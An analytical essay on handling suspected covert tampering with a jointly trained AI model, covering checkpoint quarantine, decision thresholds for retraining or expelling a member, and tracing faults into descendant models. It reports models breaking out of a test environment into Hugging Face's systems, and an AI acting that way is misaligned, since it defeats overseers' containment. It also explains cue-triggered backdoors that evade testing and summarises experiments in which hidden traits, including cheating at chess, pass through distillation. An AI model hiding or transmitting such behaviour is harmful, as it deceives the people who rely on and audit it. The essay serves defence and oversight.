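# Responding to unresolved tampering disputes over a jointly trained AI model: checkpoint quarantine, retraining, staged suspension and the right to fork

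## What an unresolved tampering dispute is

A tampering dispute is a disagreement among the joint owners of an AI model over whether one of them secretly altered it. It is unresolved when the owners who suspect tampering cannot prove it and the suspected owner cannot disprove it. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states train large models together, and one non-profit coalition has begun something similar across three countries. Partners may therefore soon need a way to handle such disputes.

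In an invented case, nine states train one large language model and share the cost. Member D uses it to draft legal memoranda on a sea boundary that it contests with Member G. D's lawyers notice that the drafts give away points they consider strong, so they write 200 questions about the boundary with G and 200 matching questions about boundaries elsewhere. The model concedes the point in 62 answers to the first set and 24 to the second. Engineers from G ran part of the training eight months earlier, and D accuses one of them of altering the model. G denies this and offers to answer written questions, but will not hand over its engineers' files. The other seven members do not know whom to believe, and all nine have meanwhile built government services on the model.

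Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 tries, so D is right that the model behaves oddly. This doesn't settle the dispute, because G attributes the odd behavior to something other than chance or tampering.

### What an insider could alter

A model of this kind consists of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. Training sets the weights through many small corrections. The model predicts a piece of text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of general text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples and ratings to teach it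 how to answer and what to refuse. Training takes months in all. At intervals the engineers save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often the optimizer's state, so that they can resume after a failure or return to an earlier point.

Tampering is a covert change to the data, code or weights that makes the model behave in a way that one party wants and the others did not agree to. People who contribute data, maintain the training code or look after the stored checkpoints each have their own opportunity to tamper. The change may affect every answer on a subject, or only the answers to inputs that contain a particular cue.

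A checkpoint is suspect if at least one member alleges that somebody tampered with it and nobody has proved or refuted the allegation. The suspicion extends to its descendants, which are any models that members made from it by further training, by merging it with another model, or by distillation (training a second model on the output of the first). After eight months, D and its partners may have dozens of descendants. If no tampering took place, D's complaint is a false alarm, even if D made it sincerely.

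### Who would train a model together

William MacAskill lays out a nine-member "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions such as deployment would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding states. Each founding state would hold part of the encrypted weights.

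*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) urges "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that lack the computing power of the United States and China, to pool chips, researchers and data. It projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and argues that no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone.

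Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allied states into tiers by what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, announced on 1 September 2026 that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models through its *Project Tapestry*, exchanging only weights and keeping each site's data on site. The coalition plans a first small base model for the end of 2026 and promises partners the right to make derivatives that they fully own.

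MacAskill and Belfield both expect a project with more members to be harder to secure. MacAskill lists this among the drawbacks of an international project, and Belfield ranks an allied project below a purely national one on security, but above a private one. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A developer at that level could probably stop an insider. Belfield's assessment is two years old, and a state project would presumably start from a higher standard than a company.

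MacAskill says the weights should be encrypted and guarded to prevent a takeover by the United States and theft by non-members. His draft treaty also requires models that nobody can realistically alter into unsafe ones. But it counts a model as safe if developers have minimised the risk of losing control of it and it would not help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan. A model that subtly biases its advice on a sea boundary would pass both tests. MacAskill calls his specifics almost certainly off-base, so the exact wording should not be given much weight. Still, the kind of tampering D alleges is modest, and it could happen in a consortium that meets every catastrophic-risk standard.

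### Why the dispute can stay open

Models can develop odd behavior without tampering. G may have published far more legal commentary on the boundary than D did, or a filter may have discarded documents in D's language as low-quality text. Tapestry's first runs produced an unplanned imbalance. The Indian site had more processors and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its peer, so the Indian model took in little from Australia.

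The same runs are also a reason to be cautious about D's questionnaire. When the Tapestry teams continued training a model on culturally specific material, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. A questionnaire can thus show a shift that hardly appears in ordinary work. D worries more that a model could answer every test question properly and still misbehave in use.

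Testing is also limited when the behaviour depends on a cue. If the behaviour appears on a fraction *p* of inputs and testers draw *n* inputs at random, the chance that they miss it entirely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, testers who try 100,000 inputs miss it about 90% of the time, and they need roughly 3/*p* inputs, or three million, for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. These figures are optimistic, because a person who wants to hide a behaviour will pick a cue that testers are unlikely to type. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10²⁰ five-word sequences, which would take more than 3,000 years to test at a billion a second.

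Auditors who hold the weights can study the model's internal computations for signs of a concealed rule. They can also have colleagues plant known hidden behaviours in copies of the model and measure what fraction their methods find. This detection rate lets them estimate how strongly a clean audit counts as evidence against tampering.

How far this helps is a matter of arithmetic. Say that one member thinks tampering as likely as not, and that the audit catches 80% of altered models and never flags a clean one. If the audit finds nothing, that member's probability of tampering should fall from 50% to

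0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A member that began at 10% ends at about 2%. Both members have read the same audit and reasoned correctly, but they may still want different responses, because a 17% chance of tampering is high for a model that drafts state papers. The 80% detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Auditors measured it on behaviours their own colleagues had planted, and a capable state may hide its tampering better. If the true detection rate against such a state is 30%, the first member should still put the chance of tampering at 41% after a clean result.

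A positive finding would not settle the dispute either. If the auditors found a rule inside the model that disfavours D, they would have shown that the rule exists, but not whether somebody put it there on purpose, or who did. G could reply that a third member planted it to split the two of them, or that D planted it itself.

A full record of each member's data contributions, the code history, the access logs and the engineers' messages might answer those questions, but it would also expose members' secrets. Abecassis and colleagues include proprietary national and industrial datasets in what a partnership would pool, and Tapestry's design keeps sensitive data permanently at the site that owns it. Tapestry's partners share no employer, jurisdiction or hardware, and no single authority directs the run, so nobody could order a search. G may be protecting a secret unrelated to the sea boundary.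 D has secrets too. Its suspicion may rest on an intelligence source, and if it published its test questions, a real culprit could train the model to pass them. Even if G opened its archive, D could suspect that G had held some of it back.

### The ByteDance case

A public example of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company accused a former intern, Tian Keyu, of altering code to disrupt its internal model training in June and July 2024. ByteDance said he did it because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It dismissed him that August and informed his university and an industry alliance. It also said that the interference affected one research project and none of its products or large language models, and that online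 rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses above ten million dollars were seriously exaggerated.

Tian denied the tampering. According to ByteDance, as reported by the Taiwanese journalist 廖 (2024) in *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉*, he repeatedly told others that a different intern was responsible and complained to the police about false rumours. The company gave this as its reason for suing. In November 2024, a district court in Beijing accepted its claim for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

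Citing a Bloomberg story, 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that the court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit his wages. Tian, who now runs a start-up, concedes that he acted wrongly, but the act he admits to is shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays the same Bloomberg story, adds that ByteDance did not respond to questions about the dismissal. Neither outlet mentions an appeal.

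Two years later, the company's and the intern's accounts still differ, and a ruling on breach of contract is consistent with either. ByteDance had advantages that D lacks. It owned the machines and the code, employed the suspect, and could sue him in a court that bound them both. Its claim was also easier to investigate, because it alleged wasted computing power, which engineers notice when runs fail, whereas D alleges a bias that somebody designed to go unnoticed. Strictly, the ByteDance affair was sabotage of training, not tampering with a model's behaviour.

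A criminal case from the same city shows what evidence it can take to refute an innocent explanation. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of his employer's AI files and insisted he had thought they were useless. Prosecutors then found messages in which he had promised an outside contact the use of the company's computing power, and they concluded that he had been clearing space for that person's model. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. Nobody disputed the deletion, and investigators could obtain his messages. In the dispute between D and G, any such messages would be on G's territory, and G's own authorities would decide whether to look for them.

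### Four responses

The consortium therefore has to act while the facts are still unsettled. It can quarantine the suspect checkpoint, which means preserving it and its descendants for examination but blocking their use and further training. It can retrain from the accepted checkpoint, the latest one that every member is willing to build on. It can restrict G in stages, starting with narrower access and moving to suspension and then expulsion. Or it can let D, or any other member, leave with a copy of the weights and start a fork, a separate line of development.

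Quarantine and retraining are model measures. They act on the model and need no finding against anyone, so G can vote for them without admitting guilt. Restriction, suspension and expulsion are member measures. They single out one state, and G will resist them as long as it denies tampering. A fork is neither, since the member that leaves acts on itself. If D's complaint is a false alarm, a model measure uses up the consortium's time and computing power, while a member measure penalises a state that did nothing wrong.

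## Choosing a response before the facts are known

The consortium can choose a response without first deciding whether D or G is right. Each response has a break-even probability, the level of suspicion at which its expected benefit equals its expected cost, and members only have to judge whether their suspicion is higher. The break-even probability may be a few per cent for a cheap measure against the model, but it is likely to be well over half for expelling a state. The cost and loss figures in the worked example are illustrative.

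### A threshold for acting on the model

Let *p* be the probability that somebody tampered with the suspect checkpoint. Let *C* be the cost of quarantining it and retraining, and *L* the loss if a tampered model stays in use. If the members act, they pay *C* whether the suspicion is right or wrong. If they carry on, they lose *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *pL* exceeds *C*, that is, when

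*p* > *C* / *L*.

Weather forecasters use this rule to advise people on precautions. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, considers a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and concludes that a forecast user should take it whenever the forecast probability of the damaging weather exceeds 10%.

Suppose that quarantine and retraining would cost the nine states $0.2 billion and that a tampered model would cost them $10 billion. Quarantine and retraining then have the lower expected cost if the chance of tampering is above 2%. At a 20% chance, continuing to use the model has an expected cost of $2 billion, ten times the cost of quarantine and retraining.

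With a threshold this low, members who disagree can still have reason to vote the same way. The two members who read the same clean audit arrived at probabilities of 17% and 2.2%, so both should vote to isolate the model. The second member's decision is close, and a cost of $0.22 billion would be enough to change it.

The threshold depends on *C*, which depends mostly on how far back in training the members have to go. The $0.2 billion is a little under a fifth of what Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading training run in 2026, so the example assumes that the members can keep most of their work. If they had to start from nothing, *C* would be $1.1 billion and the threshold 11%. The projection for 2027 is $2.8 billion, which gives a threshold of 28%. A 20% suspicion would therefore justify a fresh start in 2026 but not in 2027, unless the potential loss had grown too.

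The rule also assumes that the measure removes the whole loss. A culprit who is still in the consortium could alter the new model too. If retraining fails for this reason half the time, it prevents only half of *L* on average, and the threshold doubles to 4%.

### A threshold for expelling a member

For expulsion, what matters is the probability *g* that G did it, which can never be higher than the probability that anyone did. Let *W* be what the consortium loses by expelling an innocent member instead of keeping it, and *B* what it gains by expelling a guilty one. Expulsion pays when *gB* exceeds (1 − *g*)*W*, that is, when

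*g* > *W* / (*W* + *B*).

If *W* = 3 and *B* = 1, in any unit, the threshold is 75%. *W* is probably larger than *B*. An expelled innocent member takes its money, chips and data with it, and the remaining members learn that an unproved charge can end their membership too. Expelling a guilty member stops it from tampering again but doesn't repair the model, which the others have to isolate in any case.

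Suppose there is a 20% chance that tampering occurred and, if it did, a 50% chance that G was responsible. The probability that G is guilty is then 10%. Expulsion would gain 1 if G is guilty and lose 3 if G is innocent, an expected loss of 2.6. The consortium should isolate the model and keep G as a member. Even proof of tampering would raise the probability of G's guilt only to 50%, below the 75% at which expulsion breaks even.

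The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal verdicts in the late 1960s. In his version, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. *The Uncertainty of Proof* derives this rule step by step. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs to be 91% sure.

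Kaplan compared only the two errors. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, reviews later work that also assigns values to correct verdicts. One proposal assigns +1 to convicting a guilty person, −1 to acquitting a guilty person, −10 to convicting an innocent person and 0 to acquitting an innocent person. *W* is then 10 and *B* is 2, which gives a threshold of 83%. Other proposals keep the ten-to-one ratio between the errors but give thresholds from 55% to 95%. The nine states would therefore have to value all four outcomes, not just agree that expelling an innocent member is three times as bad as keeping a guilty one.

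The rule for the model is a special case of the same formula. Acting when the model is clean loses *C*, and acting when it has been tampered with gains *L* − *C*. Substituting these for *W* and *B* gives *C* / *L*.

American courts face a comparable decision when a party asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial, because the judge has to rule on an incomplete record. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote that the judge should minimise the harm from a mistaken ruling. The judge should grant the order if the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, multiplied by the harm it would suffer without the order, exceeds the defendant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm the order would do to the defendant. In that case, a maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and the lower court ordered the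 maker to restore the contract until trial. The maker filed for bankruptcy two months later, although Posner doubted that the injunction was the cause.

Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking and conceded that judges usually cannot quantify its terms. Nobody in the case had quantified the distributor's loss, and estimates of its unsold stock alone ranged from $10 million to almost $30 million. The harm from a biased adviser on a sea boundary is even harder to estimate. But rough figures may be enough. In the example, *L* could fall to $1 billion before a 20% suspicion no longer justified acting on the model. A more serious difference is that an injunction ends with a trial, and the consortium may never get one.

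### Ways the rule can fail

The members will not agree on *L*. A state that uses the model to translate weather bulletins has far less to lose than D. They will also disagree about the harm of a wrongful measure, partly because some expect to be subject to one. In a survey Jellema describes about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Kaplan's formula gives a threshold above 99% for the patients' answer and 12.5% for the doctors'.

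The nine states would do better to settle their figures when they form the consortium, before any of them knows whether it will be accuser or accused. Jellema proposes estimating the values, checking what threshold they produce, and revising them if it seems unreasonable. Jellema's first estimates, for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years, produced a threshold of 10%, which seemed far too low. Revised estimates raised it to about 50%. Members could abuse this method by starting from the threshold they want and inventing values to fit, but they would have to put those values on record, where the others could challenge them.

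An accuser also has an incentive to exaggerate *p*. If nine members split the cost equally, D pays about $22 million towards a quarantine and retraining. If half of the $10 billion loss would fall on D, D benefits from the measure once the probability of tampering exceeds 0.44%, while the group as a whole benefits only above 2%. If D privately believes the probability is 1%, it therefore has a reason to claim 5%.

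In the stapler case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which the maker could claim damages if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Such a bond is of limited use to the consortium, because somebody must eventually decide who was right. A charge that D pays regardless of the outcome avoids this problem. If D pays the same share of the cost as it claims of the loss, here one half, its own threshold returns to 2%, and claiming a larger share would increase the charge. However, the charge may discourage a poor member from raising a sound complaint. It would also fail to stop a member that gains more from the interruption itself than it pays, for instance because a rival depends on the model.

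With a threshold of 2%, such a member could halt the model almost at will. If it compared the model's answers on 1,000 topics and reported every gap large enough that chance would produce it only one time in twenty, it could expect about 50 complaints about a model that nobody had touched. If the real probability of tampering behind such complaints is 1%, ten rounds of quarantine and retraining would cost $2 billion and prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. Members may also stop taking alarms seriously. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, account for this by including a compliance rate in the forecasting rule.

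The consortium can protect itself by counting only tests that the accuser described before running them or that another member has repeated. D's questionnaire result would remain fairly convincing even if D had searched 1,000 topics first. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries, so the probability of finding one by luck among 1,000 topics would be below 1%.

Repeated model measures can also turn into a punishment. If the members keep discarding the stretches of training that G's engineers ran, G loses its work and its influence on the model without anyone having made a case against it. Jellema lists stigma among the harms of preventive detention, for dangerous and harmless people alike, and notes that regular review limits the damage of a wrongful decision. The consortium could review each quarantine on a fixed date and add G's private losses to *C*. If those losses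 come to $0.5 billion and G is innocent with a probability of 90%, *C* rises from $0.2 billion to $0.65 billion and the threshold from 2% to 6.5%. The 20% suspicion still exceeds the new threshold. But a third measure in a row that discards only G's work is effectively a member measure, and the members should hold it to the standard for member measures.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

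The calculation so far assumes that the members choose only once, but they can also wait and learn more. Waiting is worth most when a response is hard to undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the decision whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. It showed that there is an additional reason to postpone development if information about the consequences will arrive with time. This benefit of waiting is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

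An audit provides such an opportunity. Suppose that the members accept no earlier checkpoint, so that retraining means a fresh start for $1.1 billion. At a 20% chance of tampering, they could start at once and pay the full amount. Or they could quarantine the model and first run the audit described earlier, with its 80% detection rate. There is a 16% chance that it finds something, in which case they retrain. Otherwise they put the model back into service and accept the 4% chance that it was altered and the audit missed it. The expected cost is

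0.16 × $1.1 billion + 0.04 × $10 billion ≈ $0.58 billion.

Waiting saves about $0.52 billion, minus the cost of the audit and of leaving the model idle. But if the audit catches only 30% of altered models, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of tampering only from 20% to 15%. That is still above the 11% threshold for retraining, so the members would retrain the model whatever the auditors found, and should not wait for the audit.

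Doctors decide in a similar way whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives regardless of what the decision-maker does. In the consortium, however, the response affects what the members can learn. Quarantine preserves the checkpoint for auditors. Expelling G would probably end any access to its logs and engineers, which is a reason to delay expulsion even when the probability of guilt is somewhat above 75%. But a guilty member could use the delay to destroy records or tamper again.

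Waiting while the model stays in use can also cause irreversible harm. For example, D cannot take back a concession it has made in a negotiation. Recent events at OpenAI, the American AI company, illustrate the danger of delay, although nobody there alleged insider tampering. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI (2026) stated on 28 July, while its review was still under way, that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and closed it to researchers.

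OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models after another incident in September. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI owned those models and could pause and resume training on its own authority, but nine states training a model jointly would need rules for both decisions.

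The table compares the responses on these points. A fork is the hardest to reverse, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights once a member has taken it.

| Response | Main cost | Can the members undo it? | Does it need a finding of guilt? | Who could abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Loss of the model and its descendants while the lock lasts | Yes, if they preserve the files, but they cannot recover the lost time | No | An accuser that wants to stall the others |
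| Retraining | Computing power and delay | Partly: they can return to the preserved checkpoint but not recover the money | No | A member that wants to erase another's contribution, or a culprit who wants a second attempt |
| Restriction or suspension | The member's work and goodwill | Mostly, though the stigma may last | Yes, but a weaker one than for expulsion | A majority that wants to sideline a rival |
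| Expulsion | The member's money, chips and data | Rarely | Yes, at 75% in the example | A majority that wants to be rid of a rival |
| Fork | Divided resources and another copy of the weights to protect | No | No | A member that joined in order to leave with the weights |

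## Isolating a suspect checkpoint

The nine states can quarantine the model on the day D complains and decide later about retraining or about G. But a quarantine does little good if a copy stays in use somewhere, or if another model has inherited the same fault from the suspect checkpoint. OpenAI quarantined a family of models in July 2026, and its published account shows where a quarantine can go wrong.

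### OpenAI's quarantine of July 2026

OpenAI acted because of its own models' behavior, not an allegation of tampering. On 20 July, it found evidence linking its models to the break-in at Hugging Face, which was mostly the work of one unreleased research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that model's family had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference (running a model to get answers from it) for the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another little-used checkpoint from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed.

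The company moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies it found in their original research locations. It also began rekeying the checkpoints, which means encrypting them under new keys so the old keys no longer work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this quarantining the weights.

If all work on the family had ended by 23 July, there should have been little left for the 25 July order to stop. That order may have covered derived models that the first had left out, or the first report may have been premature. Either way, the company needed nine days to reach the last checkpoint it has reported, even though it controlled its own research systems.

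Quarantine would be harder for nine states with separate copies, and the OpenAI case offers little guidance on how they would manage it. OpenAI could tell its staff to search its servers, whereas D cannot search G's. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model, so locking it didn't interrupt any public service. Nobody inside the company had a reason to hide a copy or deny that anything was wrong. In the consortium, a state that reports having sealed its copy may have kept another, and the other eight have no sure way to find out. A quarantine can therefore protect members from unknowingly using a suspect model, but it can't stop a determined state from running it.

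### From the first stop to the release

The members begin by stopping all use and further training, either everywhere at once or service by service. A simultaneous stop is safer, but it takes down government services that have no substitute, so each state should keep an older model ready to take over. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. The nine states could likewise stop everything and soon readmit uses where a bias about sea boundaries hardly matters, such as translating weather bulletins. Engineers should save the state of running jobs before ending them, because a shutdown can erase evidence held in a machine's memory.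 Each state's traffic logs will show whether any service is still answering requests, but the other members will see those logs only if they have all agreed beforehand to share them.

The next step is to lock the weights. Before encrypting anything, a technician in each state computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and sends it to all nine members. The members then choose between one central vault and nine sealed copies. One vault is easier to guard than nine copies, but its host could swap the file, whereas nine copies can be checked against each other. If a copy's fingerprint no longer matches, that suggests somebody has altered it since the lock. New keys don't protect against anyone who made a readable copy earlier.

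Engineers routinely make such copies for tests and backups, so the members must then search for strays. A search by fingerprint is quick, but it misses any copy saved in another format, even though the model behaves the same. Comparing the weights themselves takes longer but finds more copies. OpenAI's late discovery is also a reason to search storage as well as traffic, since a rarely used checkpoint produces almost no traffic. The members should quarantine one copy of each version and delete only exact duplicates, because an old backup may predate the alleged change and help to date it. If a copy turns up after the search has officially ended, they should search everywhere again, not just delete that copy.

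Listing the descendants is easy if the consortium has kept a register of every model's parents from the start. Otherwise, staff have to work them out from job records, which show the checkpoint each training run loaded. Those records will not reveal a model that learned from text the suspect model generated, because that run loaded only a text file. The members therefore need to label synthetic data, meaning training data generated by models, with the name of the model that produced it. OpenAI's plans after the incident also include tighter identification and filtering of synthetic data, and behavioural tests for models that serve only as teachers for distillation. The members should treat a dataset with no recorded author, or a model with no recorded parent, as suspect until somebody identifies the missing author or parent.

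Evidence can disappear while the members argue about access to it. They need to preserve the training data in the order the model saw it, the code history, the optimizer's state, the access logs and the engineers' messages. G could encrypt its engineers' files, deposit the encrypted archive with the other members and keep the key. If G later opens the archive, the others can check that it has not changed since the deposit, but not whether G removed something beforehand. Missing numbers in a log or a silent week in a busy team's messages would be a warning.

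The weights are also evidence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying a hidden preference from the weights of a single trained model, which worked on nearly every model tested. Those preferences were simple, such as a liking for an animal, so the method may do worse on a bias that a state has tried to conceal.

Somebody has to decide who may open the quarantine. If D alone held the key, G could say that D had planted whatever the auditors found, and if G held it, G could refuse to open the quarantine. The members could appoint a custodian from outside the dispute or split the key so that several members have to act together. Either way, D and G could send observers. The custodian should record each opening and check the checkpoint's fingerprint before and after. An unauthorised opening, or a fingerprint that changes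 during a visit, would cast doubt on every later finding. After the incident, OpenAI likewise promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Finally, the members should set an expiry date and release conditions on the first day, before they know what the audit will find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI didn't need a fixed date because it judged for itself whether its conditions had been met. Nine states might never agree on that, so they need a date as well. The conditions should be specific enough that the members can tell on that date which are still open. Sensible ones would be that the auditors have finished a list of tests, that two members other than D and G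 have repeated D's questionnaire, and that G has made its deposit. The members could also release the model under monitoring, but this would take extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

### How a fault reaches a descendant

Further training is the most direct route, because the descendant starts with every weight of the suspect checkpoint and later training may leave a hidden behaviour in place. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and its effect is harder to predict. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that a merged model may inherit hidden behaviour from a single compromised contributor. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) cites earlier work on dilution of such behaviour, but also work in which it emerged after the merge. The members therefore can't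 rely on merging to clean a model.

One might expect distillation to pass on only what the teacher's text reveals. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that it can pass on more, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment step by step:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal and have it continue lists of numbers.
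2. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. They train a student model on the rest, without ever showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues found this when both models came from the same base model, but not when the bases differed. Their explanation is that models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training. A step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, which can pass on traits not mentioned in the text.

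*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) confirms that a shared starting model matters a great deal, but not that it is necessary. The paper trained two students on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen model had written after being told to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting was run only once, although smaller repeat runs showed the same gap.

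In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the relationship between teacher and student more systematically, using models with 160 million weights. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a control group. Among students with the same initial weights and data order as their teacher, 97% did, and their probability of naming the animal was typically 35 percentage points above the control level. When only the data order differed, 47% did, with a typical gain of 6 points. When both differed, 19% did, and the typical gain was under one point. A consortium is close to the first case, since most of its models will share a recent ancestor.

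Traits more complicated than a liking for cats can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with a harmless hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers followed the rule in 23.5% of such prompts and never answered in French when the name was a man's. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a hidden rule for refusing requests passed weakly through a teacher's text, but substantially more strongly when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible word.

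Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They trace it to LoRA, a training method that saves resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of new ones, and they report that it disappears when all the weights are trained. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student model gave the wolf as its answer 50.4% of the time when it saw the same opening instruction as in training, but only 12.9% of the time when it saw none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, did observe transfer when they trained all the weights, though in much smaller models. A distilled model may therefore well be clean, but a clean result under one form of prompt is weak evidence that it is.

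These experiments also exclude the most ordinary route, learning a trait from the visible content of the text, because the researchers removed every trace of the trait to study the hidden effect alone. If members train a new model on legal memoranda that the suspect checkpoint wrote, any bias about the boundary is visible in the text, and the new model can learn it whatever model family it belongs to. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, other studies have found that even hidden traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers.

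A model that only grades another model's answers still has some influence on it, though less. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge that preferred one animal. The students' preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 variants of the experiment. The shifts were typically too small to change the animal a student chose, and Kim and Choi detected none with judges from another model family. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a judge could pass on its preference just by marking which of two answers was better. In some cases the effect grew in a second round of training, so members have reason to replace a suspect grader quickly.

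Members may also have built the suspect model into another system. Amjith and colleagues gave an image generator a language model with a hidden preference for an animal to read users' requests, and the generator then drew that animal more often. None of these experiments covers a suspect model that has written the code for training other models. In that case, members can read the code or have another team rewrite it, and they need to lock the resulting models only if the code is faulty or nobody can check it.

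### Which of six models to lock

Suppose the nine states have six models, M1 to M6, and put the chance that somebody tampered with M2 at 20%. For each of the other models, they estimate the chance that it shares M2's fault if M2 has one. Multiplying that estimate by 20% gives the overall chance that the model has the fault. If the loss from locking a model for the agreed term is a fiftieth of the loss that locking it could prevent, the threshold for locking it is 2%, the same as in the earlier example.

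| Model | Origin | Chance of sharing M2's fault | Overall chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Checkpoint from before G's engineers took over | 0% | 0% | Leave open, seal a spare copy |
| M2 | Suspect checkpoint from the end of their shift | 100% | 20% | Lock |
| M3 | Legal drafting assistant, further trained from M2 | 90% | 18% | Lock |
| M4 | Average of M3 and a translation model descended from M1 | 50% | 10% | Lock |
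| M5 | Small model that started from M1 and learned from M3's summaries of trade statistics | 30% | 6% | Lock, then test |
| M6 | Model from an unrelated family whose answers M3 graded | 2% | 0.4% | Keep in use, test |

The inheritance figures are illustrative, and the experiments support their ranking better than their exact values. This hardly matters for most of the models. M4 would stay above the threshold even if its chance of inheriting the fault were 15% instead of 50%. M6 counts as a descendant because it learned from M3's grades, but the members can reasonably exempt it because even proof that M2 was altered would raise M6's chance of having the fault only to 2%. If M6 had learned from M3's memoranda instead, an inheritance chance of 15% would be plausible, and the overall chance of 3% would justify a lock.

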